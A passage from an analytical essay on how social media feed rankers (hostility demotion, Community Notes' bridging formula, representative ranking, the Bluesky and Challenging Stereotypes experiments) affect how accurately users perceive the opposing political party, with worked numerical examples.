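Whether hiding hostile posts makes perception more accurate depends partly on who wrote them, but the scoring rules treat hostile posts from either side alike. When a Democratic activist calls Republicans traitors, a Democrat who reads the post learns very little about Republicans, and what she does learn is probably wrong, so hiding the post shouldn't make her view of them less accurate. But when a Republican calls Democrats traitors, the post is evidence of what at least one Republican thinks.

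The experiment on X may be more informative about attacks from a user's own side. The researchers chose the extra posts at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Many were presumably attacks on the other party by people the participant would agree with. This may be why adding about 11 posts a day cooled feelings roughly as much as demoting 85 a day warmed them.

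When hostile posts come from the out-group itself, accuracy depends on how common they were in the feed originally. Suppose that 10% of a party's supporters are openly hostile, and that users treat the posts they see from that party as a fair sample. Suppose also that the ranker cuts the hostile posts by 91%, as in the experiment.

| Hostile share of the party's posts before | Hostile share after | Error before | Error after |
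|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7% | +20 points | −6.3 points |
| 18% | 1.9% | +8 points | −8.1 points |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0 | −9.0 points |

In this example, the cut makes users more accurate only if the feed had been showing hostility at nearly twice its real rate or more. Feeds may well do this, since a few toxic accounts produce so much of the content. Even then, a cut this deep leaves users believing that the other side is less hostile than it is. A milder demotion would bring them closer to the truth, but to choose its strength, the designer would need to know the real rate of hostility, which the hostility score doesn't measure.

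Removing hostile posts can also correct one belief while distorting another. Few people post abuse, but dislike of the other party is widespread, as the survey by Lees and colleagues showed. A user who stops seeing hostile posts may estimate more accurately how many opponents would threaten her, but less accurately how many dislike her party.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

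Bridging-based ranking depends on who approves of a post, not on its tone. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to possibly misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system decides which notes to show to everyone.

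An early version approved a note when at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. This gave an advantage to whichever side turned up in greater numbers. The later version tries to explain each rating as a sum of four parts:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The baseline μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the user term iᵤ is how much more lenient this rater is than average. The term fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note term iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. X uses only this term to decide whether to show a note publicly, and shows it if the term is at least 0.40.

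The program has no information about anyone's party. It uses only the table of ratings and searches for the numbers that best reproduce it, so raters who tend to agree with each other get similar viewpoint numbers.

In a made-up example, two notes have 20 ratings each. The baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (so their user terms are 0), and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

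| | Divisive note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slant (fₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term (iₙ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shown to everyone | No | Yes |

Both notes would have passed the 84% rule. For the divisive note, the formula has to give 1 for left-leaning raters (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) and 0 for right-leaning raters (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5), which is possible only with a slant of −0.5 and a note term of 0.1. For the bridging note, the prediction is 0.9 on each side, so the slant is 0 and the note term is 0.5.

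In this simplified version, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the baseline. If all ten left-leaning raters and eight of ten right-leaning raters approved of a note, it would also get 0.5. The calculation mainly corrects for unequal turnout and doesn't require the two sides to like a note equally.

Suppose every rater so far leans left and found the note helpful. The formula must add 0.6 to the baseline to fit their ratings, and any split between the note term and the viewpoint match would do. Wojcik and colleagues choose between these splits by penalizing large values, with a penalty on the note term five times as heavy as the one on slant. The total penalty is lowest when the note term contributes 0.1 and the viewpoint match contributes 0.5. A note therefore can't reach the threshold with support from only one side, however many people on that side rate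 it.

After fitting the formula once, the program drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time and people who have written too many unhelpful notes. It then fits the formula again. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and malicious people, but presumably also some who honestly disagree with the consensus.

In a survey experiment with Twitter users in April 2022, people who saw a note picked by the formula were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post's claim. In an earlier wave, notes picked by this type of formula reduced agreement by 41%, and notes picked by the 84% rule reduced it by 22%. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

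This is an improvement in factual accuracy, but only about the claims in particular posts, and it came from asking volunteers whether a note gave helpful context. A like on an ordinary post doesn't answer that question, since it may only mean that the post was funny or that a friend wrote it.

### Bridging as a goal for whole feeds

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn extend the idea to anything that directs people's attention, from feeds to citizens' assemblies. They define the goal of bridging as more "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which should allow productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Understanding opponents arguably includes seeing them accurately, so this goal overlaps with accurate perception.

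The signals a platform would use to pursue this goal overlap much less with accurate perception of opposing groups. The best known is diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the author. Another is whether reactions to a post split into two opposed camps. A platform could also survey users about their feelings toward the other party, or use a language model to detect contempt, much as Jia and colleagues did. Ovadya and Thorburn also mention showing people more posts from unfamiliar sources, but consider this signal questionable because some research suggests it can worsen relations.

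They also point out that a platform could increase diverse approval by promoting puppy videos, which would do nothing for political discussion. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest that a ranker may need to take topics into account to keep all of them represented.

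People most need to know what the other side thinks about controversial topics. If abortion rarely appears in the feed, users can't learn from it that their opponents' views on abortion vary. Comparing posts only with others on the same topic would bring the subject back, but the posts about it would still be the ones that both sides find agreeable. Those posts might at first help correct users who exaggerate the distance between the parties, but after seeing enough of them, these users could end up underestimating it.

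Bridging seems to be better established in notes than in feeds. X's published formula for its main feed has no term for approval across a divide. Facebook has experimented with one, according to internal documents that Haugen disclosed, looking for patterns of positive interaction between different kinds of users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that two smaller platforms have gone further. Sparkable, a non-profit, promotes posts that earn high ratings from users who have disagreed on other topics. The video site Dailymotion announced a feed in 2023 that mixes in videos with a strong or different opinion on subjects the user already watches, which is closer to showing people unfamiliar views than to rewarding shared approval. The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues also included bridging rankers.

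Outside social media, the discussion tool Polis, which Taiwan has used for public consultations, groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and highlights the comments that all the groups support. It also maps the groups and shows how each one voted, so participants can see where they disagree as well. A feed that showed only the top-ranked comments would lose that information.

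### An experiment that measured beliefs

Most tests of alternative rankers measure feelings, but in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) measured what people believed before and after reading a feed. They wrote 72 short posts based on real ones, with six arguments for and six against each of six claims. Three claims were opinions: that platforms should never remove content, that all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and that religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts with a definite answer, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

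First, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or skipped each post. They upvoted 57% of posts that supported their existing view and 24% of those that opposed it. The researchers used these votes to build five kinds of feed, each with three posts per claim, and randomly assigned each of 995 other people to one kind.

| Ranking rule | Posts that a liberal sees |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up and down together |
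| Personalized engagement | Those with the most upvotes from liberals |
| Bridging | Those with the most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes |
| "Intelligence-based" | Those with the largest sum of conservative upvotes and liberal passes |

For conservatives, the results of the two personalized rules were reversed. The "intelligence-based" rule shows people posts that the other side valued and their own side passed over, in the hope that these posts contain inconvenient facts.

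Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the feed. Burton and colleagues measured consensus on the matters of opinion by how much the spread of answers shrank. For the forecasts, they measured how far the group's average and individuals' answers moved toward the outcome. They then drew thousands of groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group with one kind of feed did better than a group with another. A result of 50% means no difference.

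| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalized engagement, the rule most like those of commercial platforms, did worst on consensus and accuracy, although its readers found the posts more insightful than readers of any other feed did. Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement but less than every other rule, including random choice. The intelligence-based feed made people more accurate than most other feeds did, but plain engagement ranking made them much more accurate still.

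Some of the publicity left out that last result. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based rule improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking". In the 2024 figures, it improved accuracy only compared with personalized engagement ranking. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version again reports partial support for both alternatives and the worst results for personalized engagement.

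The percentages are uncertain because each condition had only about 200 people, and drawing thousands of overlapping groups from them adds no new information. Each average also covers just three claims, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* reports that the effects varied greatly from claim to claim. A rule could look good or bad just because it happened to select one persuasive post about the stock market.

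The bridging rule was also a weak version of ranking by approval from both sides. It ranked posts by the balance of upvotes and ignored their number, so a post with five upvotes from each side would outrank one with 150 from liberals and 140 from conservatives. The poor result for consensus is therefore little evidence against a formula like the one behind Community Notes, which rewards high approval on both sides.

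The experiment also didn't ask participants what they thought the other side believed. One forecast was about President Biden's approval rating, but that concerns the opinions of Americans in general. More consensus can also make perceptions less accurate. If liberals and conservatives move closer together on religion while their beliefs about each other stay the same, people who already exaggerated the gap will be further from the truth.

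Still, the intelligence-based rule comes closer than bridging to what an accuracy ranker would need, since it uses evidence of what the other side values. But the way it combines votes can favor bland posts. In a made-up example with 100 raters on each side, 80 conservatives upvote a post against gun control, while 90 liberals downvote it and 10 pass. Its score for liberal readers is the 80 conservative upvotes plus the 10 liberal passes, or 90. A bland post about hunting gets 55 conservative upvotes and 60 liberal passes, for a score of 115. Liberals would see the hunting post first, although the gun control post is a better guide to what conservatives think. Ranking by conservative upvotes alone would avoid this, though it would still leave out views that only a minority of conservatives hold.

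### A post that both sides like and that misleads both

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans support a certain gun law, but a post says that 60% of each party supports it and that only politicians disagree about it. Readers in both parties like the post because it makes ordinary people look reasonable, and two of them believe it.

| | Truth | Guess before | Guess after | Error before | Error after |
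|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat's guess about Republicans | 25% | 10% | 60% | −15 points | +35 points |
| A Republican's guess about Democrats | 80% | 95% | 60% | +15 points | −20 points |

Both readers thought the parties were further apart than they are. After reading the post, both think there is no gap, which is even further from the truth. The post's hostility score would be close to the minimum of 8, because it contains no insults and little emotion. A bridging ranker would measure high approval on both sides and no slant. Either ranker would rank posts like this highly, and writers who want attention would soon learn to produce them.

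Requiring approval from both sides helps to remove mistakes that only one side makes, because the other side objects, but it can't be relied on to remove mistakes that both sides make. *Bridging Systems* raises a similar concern about prejudice against a minority group, which some people on the left and the right may share. Beliefs about the parties are especially prone to this problem. Dias and colleagues found that people underestimate the variety of views in their own party nearly as much as in the other, so Republican readers can't be counted on to notice when a post is wrong about Republicans.

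## Showing the other side in proportion

A post's tone and the approval it attracts are poor evidence of how common its view is. Representative ranking, the feed design that comes closest to the goal of accurate perception, shows a group's members and views in proportion to their real share. If one Republican in twenty wants to abolish a certain tax, about one in twenty of the Republican posts on that tax should call for abolishing it, however popular those posts are.

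The idea owes much to *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks* (Brady, Jackson, Lindström and Crockett, 2023), which argues that people learn about their society partly by attending to content that is moral, emotional, prestigious or about their own group, and that engagement ranking shows them too much of it. The paper proposes that rankers limit this content and show a more diverse set of posts that the user might still find interesting.

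### Counting people instead of posts

In a made-up example, an out-group has 100 members, whose views lie on a scale that runs up to 10. Five hardliners hold position 10 and write 12 posts each, or 60 in all. The other 95 hold position 6. Of these, 40 write one post each and 55 never post.

| What the reader's impression is based on | Hardliners' share | Average position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
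| Every post | 60% | 8.4 | +2.2 |
| At most five posts per author | 38% | 7.5 | +1.3 |
| Each author counted once | 11% | 6.4 | +0.2 |
| All 100 members (the truth) | 5% | 6.2 | 0 |

Counting each author once removes about nine-tenths of the error. A ranker could do this by choosing an author at random and then one of that author's posts, or by dividing the weight of each post by the number its author wrote. A cap of five posts per author is simpler but leaves more than half of the error. (Whether any of this is fair to people who post a lot is a question for a later section.)

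*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feed that represents a platform's posts from one that represents its users. A chronological feed roughly represents the posts, while a feed that counts each author once comes closer to representing the users. Neither feed necessarily represents a party's voters.

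In the example, the small remaining error comes from members who stay silent. All the hardliners post, but only 40 of the other 95 members do, so hardliners make up 11% of authors but 5% of members. If an outside poll showed that hardliners were 5% of the group, the ranker could correct the error by multiplying each hardliner's weight by 0.45 and everyone else's by 1.07, which would bring the average to exactly 6.2.

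The error stays small only because the silent members agree with the moderates who post. Suppose the 55 silent members held position 4 instead. The true average would be 5.1, but counting each author once would still give 6.4 because the posts would be the same. The platform couldn't detect the problem from its posting records, and reweighting wouldn't solve it because there would be no posts from position 4 for the ranker to promote.

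Chance matters too, since most users see few posts by any one group. If a user sees posts by ten of the 45 authors, chosen at random, there is a 27% chance that none is a hardliner. Otherwise, hardliners make up at least a tenth of the authors the user sees, twice their real share of the group. These errors should shrink over months of reading if users remember more than the latest few posts.

Even a perfectly proportional feed could leave users with an exaggerated picture of the other side. In the 2023 experiments on outrage by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, readers seemed to give the angriest posts extra weight when they judged a whole network. To correct for that, a designer would have to show hardliners at less than their real share. Someone who cares about accurate beliefs should accept this if surveys show that it works, but it would be much harder to defend to the hardliners than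 a proportional feed.

### Adding poll results

A platform could also put poll results in the feed. For example, a small chart next to a post about a tax could show where Republican voters stand on the tax. In the altered example, the chart would show that more than half of the group holds position 4, which no selection of posts could show.

The chart should show the full range of opinion, since people underestimate how much opponents differ from one another even when they get the average right. The platform might also ask users to guess the answer before they see it, since guessing alone seemed to produce most of the extra warmth in Ahler and Sood's experiment.

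Poll results also have drawbacks. Users can scroll past a chart, and those who distrust pollsters may not believe it. Polls cover only a limited number of questions, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded, as the disputes over *The Perception Gap* showed. A chart also shows how many people hold a view but not why, so a reader could learn that 30% of Republicans support a law and still think their reasons are stupid or malicious.

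It may be better to set the mix of posts using polls. If 30% of Republicans support the law, three of every ten Republican posts about it would come from supporters. The ranker would need to identify each author's party and position, and programs that sort posts make many mistakes. When Brady, Doyle and colleagues checked the program they used to detect posts about social groups, its labels matched those of human coders only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a language model whose labels matched 80% of the time.

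Even 80% accuracy may be too low for finding a small minority. Suppose hardliners write 5% of posts and a classifier mislabels one post in five, for hardliners and moderates alike. It would label 23% of posts as hardline, and only about one in six of those labels would be right. A ranker that relied on these labels to limit hardline posts would mostly limit posts by moderates.

Platforms could also poll their own users. A referee for Brady, Doyle and colleagues suggested placing poll questions in participants' feeds to measure behaviour. Such polls could collect opinions from people who read but never post, though the platform would still have to correct for who chooses to answer.

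### Why more opposing posts may not help

Many proposals for better feeds would show people more posts from the other side, which does not make the mix of those posts more representative. In the first example, a reader who sees twice as many of the group's posts still sees an average position of 8.4, and probably becomes more confident in it. Even a few posts from typical members could give the reader a fairer picture.

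Three large experiments on exposure to opposing views had quite different results. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter bot that retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

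Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, invited Facebook users to subscribe to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who were offered outlets from the other side became less negative toward the opposing party, but their political opinions didn't change. A referee for the Bluesky study noted that the effect on affective polarization was only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations in a sample of 17,635.

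*Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Facebook reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for about 23,000 people during the 2020 election. These users then saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but their affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims didn't measurably change.

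None of these experiments tried to show the other side in proportion. Bail's bot showed Republicans posts from prominent liberals, who probably don't represent the average Democrat's views well, and Levy's participants saw posts from news outlets rather than voters. This could explain why one treatment backfired and another helped a little, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and outcome, so comparing them can't confirm that explanation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a later version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, similarly suggests that treatments based on exposure give mixed results because their effects are diffuse.

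The main outcomes in all three were people's own opinions and feelings, so the results don't show whether anyone's beliefs about the other side became more accurate.

### The Bluesky experiment

Brady, Doyle and colleagues did measure such beliefs. They chose Bluesky because it lets outsiders build feeds, so they could write the rankers themselves. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used the platform and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

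- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The engagement feed favoured popular posts that resembled those the user had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking and adjusted only the political posts. It lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones.

Google's Perspective tool scored the posts. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Participants had to keep their assigned feed as the default, log in twice a day and answer a weekly survey. In all, 1,475 people completed the study, and dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

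The researchers sampled about 100,000 Bluesky posts a day to find out what people were posting. Nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article in Kellogg Insight, which is published by the business school where Brady works. After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increase in any type of content was nearly 80%, also after the election. A summary of the paper on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website gives that figure for moral outrage.

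The diversified feed contained fewer toxic, political and outraged posts than the engagement feed, but the overall change was modest. According to Giglietto's summary, moral, emotional and group-related content fell by 6 to 7%. The chronological feed, which used no scoring, came closest to the real mix of posts on the platform.

### What participants believed about others

Each week, participants estimated what percentage of Bluesky posts were political, toxic and so on. They also rated how appropriate other people on Bluesky would find it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers compared the estimates with their sample of posts, and the ratings with participants' own views of what is appropriate. The table gives Brady, Doyle and colleagues' estimates of the average errors before the election, adjusted for how often people logged in. A plus sign means people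 guessed too high.

| Belief | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Diversified feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political | +36.6 | +33.4 | +33.3 |
| Share of posts that are toxic | +32.8 | +29.0 | +30.5 |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts | +2.1 | −3.2 | +0.3 |

Participants greatly overestimated how common political and toxic posts were, whichever feed they had. People with the engagement feed overestimated slightly less than people with the chronological feed, even though they saw more such posts. Their estimates were therefore more accurate, although the researchers describe them as less accurate. The diversified feed was not significantly better than the engagement feed at correcting these beliefs, even among participants whose feeds had changed the most. After the election, the differences between the engagement and chronological feeds mostly disappeared.

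No feed would probably remove all of this error, because much of it may come from how people answer questions about percentages rather than from what they had seen. When 6% of posts were toxic, participants' guesses must have averaged well over 30%. The hedging formula that roughly reproduced Ahler and Sood's results, with the same weights, turns a true 6% into a guess of 32%.

The feeds changed how tolerant of toxic posts participants thought others were. Those with the engagement feed underestimated others' tolerance, while those with the diversified feed were almost exactly right on average. The two university accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that users with the engagement feed underestimated their network's tolerance, but Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which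 would mean that they overestimated others' tolerance. The researchers' figures support Kellogg Insight's version.

Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw angry replies, and that people who see the fighting conclude that others disapprove. If so, a more hostile feed can make hostility seem less acceptable, which complicates the usual argument that angry feeds make anger seem normal. The average errors were also small. People with the engagement feed were about 3 points too low on a 100-point scale, and people with the chronological feed about 2 points too high, so the engagement feed did only slightly worse. Averages this close to zero can also result from large individual errors in both directions that cancel out.

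Perceived animosity matters most for seeing the out-group accurately. Participants used a feeling thermometer to estimate how Republicans and Democrats feel about each other. The engagement feed led people to perceive more dislike than the chronological feed did, especially after the election. According to Giglietto's summary, the increases after the election were about 4.5 points for the other party's dislike and 3.5 points for participants' own party's, and the diversified feed did not significantly change perceived animosity.

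According to Kellogg Insight, people with the engagement feed "overestimated partisan animosity". The analysis showed that they perceived more of it, but didn't compare their estimates with how the two parties really felt. An overestimate is plausible, given what Lees and colleagues found after the 2020 election, but someone who had underestimated the animosity at first would have become more accurate.

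The study found no effect from the diversified feed, but this is weak evidence against it. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.2 SD, at least four times what ranking changes typically produce, so they could easily have missed a small but useful improvement.

### Behaviour and enjoyment

According to both university accounts, neither ranker significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared heated content overall. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement, according to Giglietto's summary.

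Such behaviour was so rare that the experiment could rule out only very large changes. For most types of content, Brady, Doyle and colleagues could exclude falls of more than roughly 50 to 70% and increases of more than roughly 100 to 175%, so engagement with some types could have doubled without the researchers detecting it.

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. People logged in about equally often with all three feeds, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day, so the login counts are weak evidence of whether people would keep using the diversified feed by choice.

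### How much of the effect came from proportion

The two university accounts also differ on what the diversified ranker did. Northwestern University lists lowering toxic posts and raising constructive ones among the ranker's rules, and the technical documentation published with the paper confirms this. Kellogg Insight instead describes the ranker as a way to make the loudest accounts less prominent and quotes Brady as denying "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". It says divisive posts became rarer even though nobody had told the algorithm to moderate them.

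The ranker targeted toxic posts directly, so the drop in them can't be credited to proportion alone. Neither can the more accurate beliefs about what others tolerate or the greater enjoyment. Any of these might come from hearing less from prolific accounts, seeing less rudeness, or both. A feed that only demoted toxic posts might have done just as well.

Referees raised this problem before the experiment began. Brady, Doyle and colleagues had called their design "representative diversification", and one referee objected that it didn't aim to be representative and that randomly chosen posts would be more so. They replied that random posts would be less engaging, so platforms would be less likely to adopt such a feed, but they changed the name. Another referee thought that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing of the three.

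In a pilot test with Bluesky posts, the diversified feed showed toxic posts in nearly their true proportion but overrepresented constructive ones. Toxic posts made up about 2.9% of all posts in the pilot, 4.3% of the top 250 ranked by engagement, and 2.8% of the top 250 in the diversified feed. Constructive posts made up 2.0% of the diversified feed, compared with 1.4% of all posts, so the feed showed them at about 1.4 times their actual rate.

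In the full experiment, however, the diversified feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. Second, people who posted a lot wrote more toxic posts than others but also more constructive ones, so limiting their posts removed some thoughtful political commentary. The worked example is therefore too simple in assuming that everyone who posts a lot is a hardliner.

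The limit on prolific authors was also loose, because it reset every day and affected only people who posted more than five times in 24 hours. If the hardliners in the example spread their 12 posts over a week, none of them would reach the limit, and they would still write 60% of the group's posts. The experiment also compared the feeds with the mix of all posts on Bluesky, in which prolific authors count many times. It therefore couldn't show how well the diversified feed represented users, which is what the feed's designers wanted it to do.

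Bluesky's users lean to the left, so Democrats with the diversified feed mostly saw a different selection of posts from their own side. That may be useful, since people also misjudge their own party, but it is a poor test of whether a feed can correct beliefs about opponents. A better experiment would use a platform where supporters of both parties are highly active. It would compare an engagement feed with one that only gives authors equal weight, one that only demotes toxic posts, and one that does both. Participants would estimate what the other party's voters believe, and researchers would check their answers against a poll of those voters.

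## Showing posts that break stereotypes, and the six-month trial of five rankers

In a counter-stereotypical post, someone takes a position that people don't expect from their political side. A Republican mayor might defend abortion rights, for example, or a liberal columnist might call for less immigration. A ranker called Challenging Stereotypes adds such posts to the feed to correct users' beliefs about their opponents. Siddarth Srinivasan's team designed it for a competition run by Stray and colleagues, who tested it alongside four other rankers around the 2024 US presidential election.

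### Which mistakes the ranker targets

Srinivasan's team had three kinds of mistake in mind. People overestimate how extreme and how alike their opponents' opinions are. They expect opponents to see their side as more extreme, less human and less democratic than those opponents really do. They also assume their own side will think badly of them for engaging with opponents, although research has found that doing so improves a person's reputation.

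Many of the posts the ranker selects come from "surprising validators", people an audience trusts who say something it doesn't want to hear. Their credibility with the audience makes them harder to dismiss. *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2013) uses the idea to explain why showing people both sides of an argument can push their views further apart. One reason is that people who already agree with a message take it as true, while those who disagree conclude that it is false and perhaps a sign of desperation. Another is that the same message brings back different memories for different people.

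In a made-up example, a Democrat thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain limit on immigration would raise wages. She believes a conservative news site would claim that it would whether or not this was true, so reading the claim there leaves her estimate at 10%. She thinks a liberal columnist would make the same claim 30% of the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false. Reading it in his column therefore multiplies her odds by six, from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance.

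The columnist has changed the user's mind about wages and perhaps shown her that Democrats differ among themselves, but the user has learned nothing directly about how many Republicans want the limit or why. Surprising validators on a user's own side can therefore make her more open to an opponent's argument without correcting her picture of the opponents. Posts in which opponents break with their own party are more useful for correcting that picture.

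### From a list of sources to a changed feed

The ranker draws posts from a fixed list of 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 accounts on X and 95 Reddit forums. The team asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sources in politics, entertainment, technology, journalism and academia, and added large accounts from X. They then dropped sources that rarely produced suitable posts.

The system regularly collects new posts from these sources and sends them to GPT-4o with one long prompt. The model explains each post, analyses its tone, predicts which political groups would like or distrust it, and then judges whether it is "ideologically surprising". The prompt's examples of surprising posts include a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for Black Americans, Trump supporters who confront white supremacists at a rally, and Texas producing more solar energy than California. Its examples of unsurprising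 posts include a Republican who wants lower taxes and a liberal who wants stricter gun control.

The same prompt produces the scores for the quality filters, which remove posts that are sexually explicit, trivial, too specialised for a general audience, conspiratorial, very pessimistic or likely to provoke outrage. Other filters depend on the platform. On X and Facebook, for instance, a post must make sense on its own and not be sarcastic.

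Another filter removes strongly partisan posts. GPT-4o rates each post from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal), and the ranker keeps only posts that score between 2.1 and 5.9. This excludes posts rated 2 ("conservative") or 6 ("liberal") as well as the extreme ones.

Each remaining post gets two scores. The first ranges from 0 to 1, reflects how strongly the post challenges a political stereotype, and is the same for every user. The second reflects a mismatch between the post and its source, and depends on the user's views. Participants had given their positions on nine subjects, including immigration, abortion, climate change and Donald Trump. GPT-4o estimates each post's position on the same subjects, so the system can calculate how closely the post matches the user's views. The average match across a source's posts shows how much the user tends to agree with that source.

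The mismatch score is high when a user agrees with the source more than with the post, or the reverse. A Democrat who usually agrees with The Daily Beast might see one of its posts questioning a climate policy she supports, or a Fox News post that she mostly agrees with. This idea was central to the team's original proposal, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge named one of eight finalists from 21 entries.

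A post's final score is the higher of its two scores. The mismatch score can't go much above 0.9, so the posts that most clearly challenge stereotypes come first in the queue. When the user opens a feed, a small, fast program finds the most political 20% of posts, and the ranker replaces them with posts from the queue, alternating between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning ones. On X, it replaces ten posts in a batch of 50. If only four of the 50 were political, it would also replace six nonpolitical posts, making the feed more political.

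### Correcting one error by adding another

The ranker selects posts because they are atypical, and its scoring doesn't account for how many people in a party hold the view. In another made-up example, a quarter of Republicans support a subsidy for wind farms. A Democrat's feed contains 20 posts about the subsidy by Republicans, only one of them in favour, and she takes these posts as a fair sample. The table shows what happens as the ranker replaces opposing posts with supportive ones.

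| Opposing posts replaced | Supportive share of Republican posts | Error in her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −20 points |
| 4 | 25% | 0 |
| 8 | 45% | +20 points |
| 12 | 65% | +40 points |

Four replacements would make her estimate right, while eight would make it as wrong as it was at first, but in the opposite direction. The ranker has no estimate of the true share, so it can't choose between four and eight.

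This may matter less in practice, because the ranker leaves four-fifths of the feed unchanged. If the rest shows mostly hardliners, adding some posts by dissenters could bring the whole mix closer to reality. A user who badly misjudges the other party might even need an unrepresentative feed for a while, but the designer would then have to keep measuring the user's beliefs and show fewer of these posts as the beliefs became more accurate. Challenging Stereotypes used the same share for everyone throughout the trial.

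The choice of sources also limits what users can learn about ordinary voters. On X, Mediaite, The Hill, Fox News, the Washington Examiner and Politico supplied the most top-scoring posts. On Facebook, the top five sources were also all news outlets. A headline about a senator defying his party is good evidence that he did, but his defiance may have made the news because it is rare. Reddit's top sources were discussion forums, such as those for centrists and conservatives, so they probably better reflected what ordinary people say.

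*Who is the Party?* (2025) provides some experimental support for the basic idea. It tested the theory that people build their stereotype of a group from the examples that come most easily to mind. Partisans saw members of the other party who either fit the ideological stereotype or broke it. Those who saw the stereotype-breakers viewed the party as more moderate and felt better about it than those who saw stereotypical members.

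That comparison shows that examples affect beliefs, but a more moderate picture isn't always more accurate. The difference between the two groups could also come partly from stereotypical examples making beliefs worse. In a real feed, a reader can treat a Republican who supports abortion rights as an exception, especially if the next ten Republicans they see don't.

### How the trial worked

The competition supplied three of the trial's five rankers. Stray and colleagues chose the other two themselves, with some funding from Google Jigsaw, whose Perspective software those rankers use to score posts. The five worked as follows:

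- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they scored well on reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It didn't add or remove anything.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same scores but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and stereotyping. It also only changed the order.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that broke political stereotypes or didn't match their source. It left comments alone.
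- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with posts on such issues that both average Republicans and average Democrats would supposedly find valuable, interesting and engaging. GPT-4o-mini predicted this approval, so the ranker didn't use real votes as Community Notes does.
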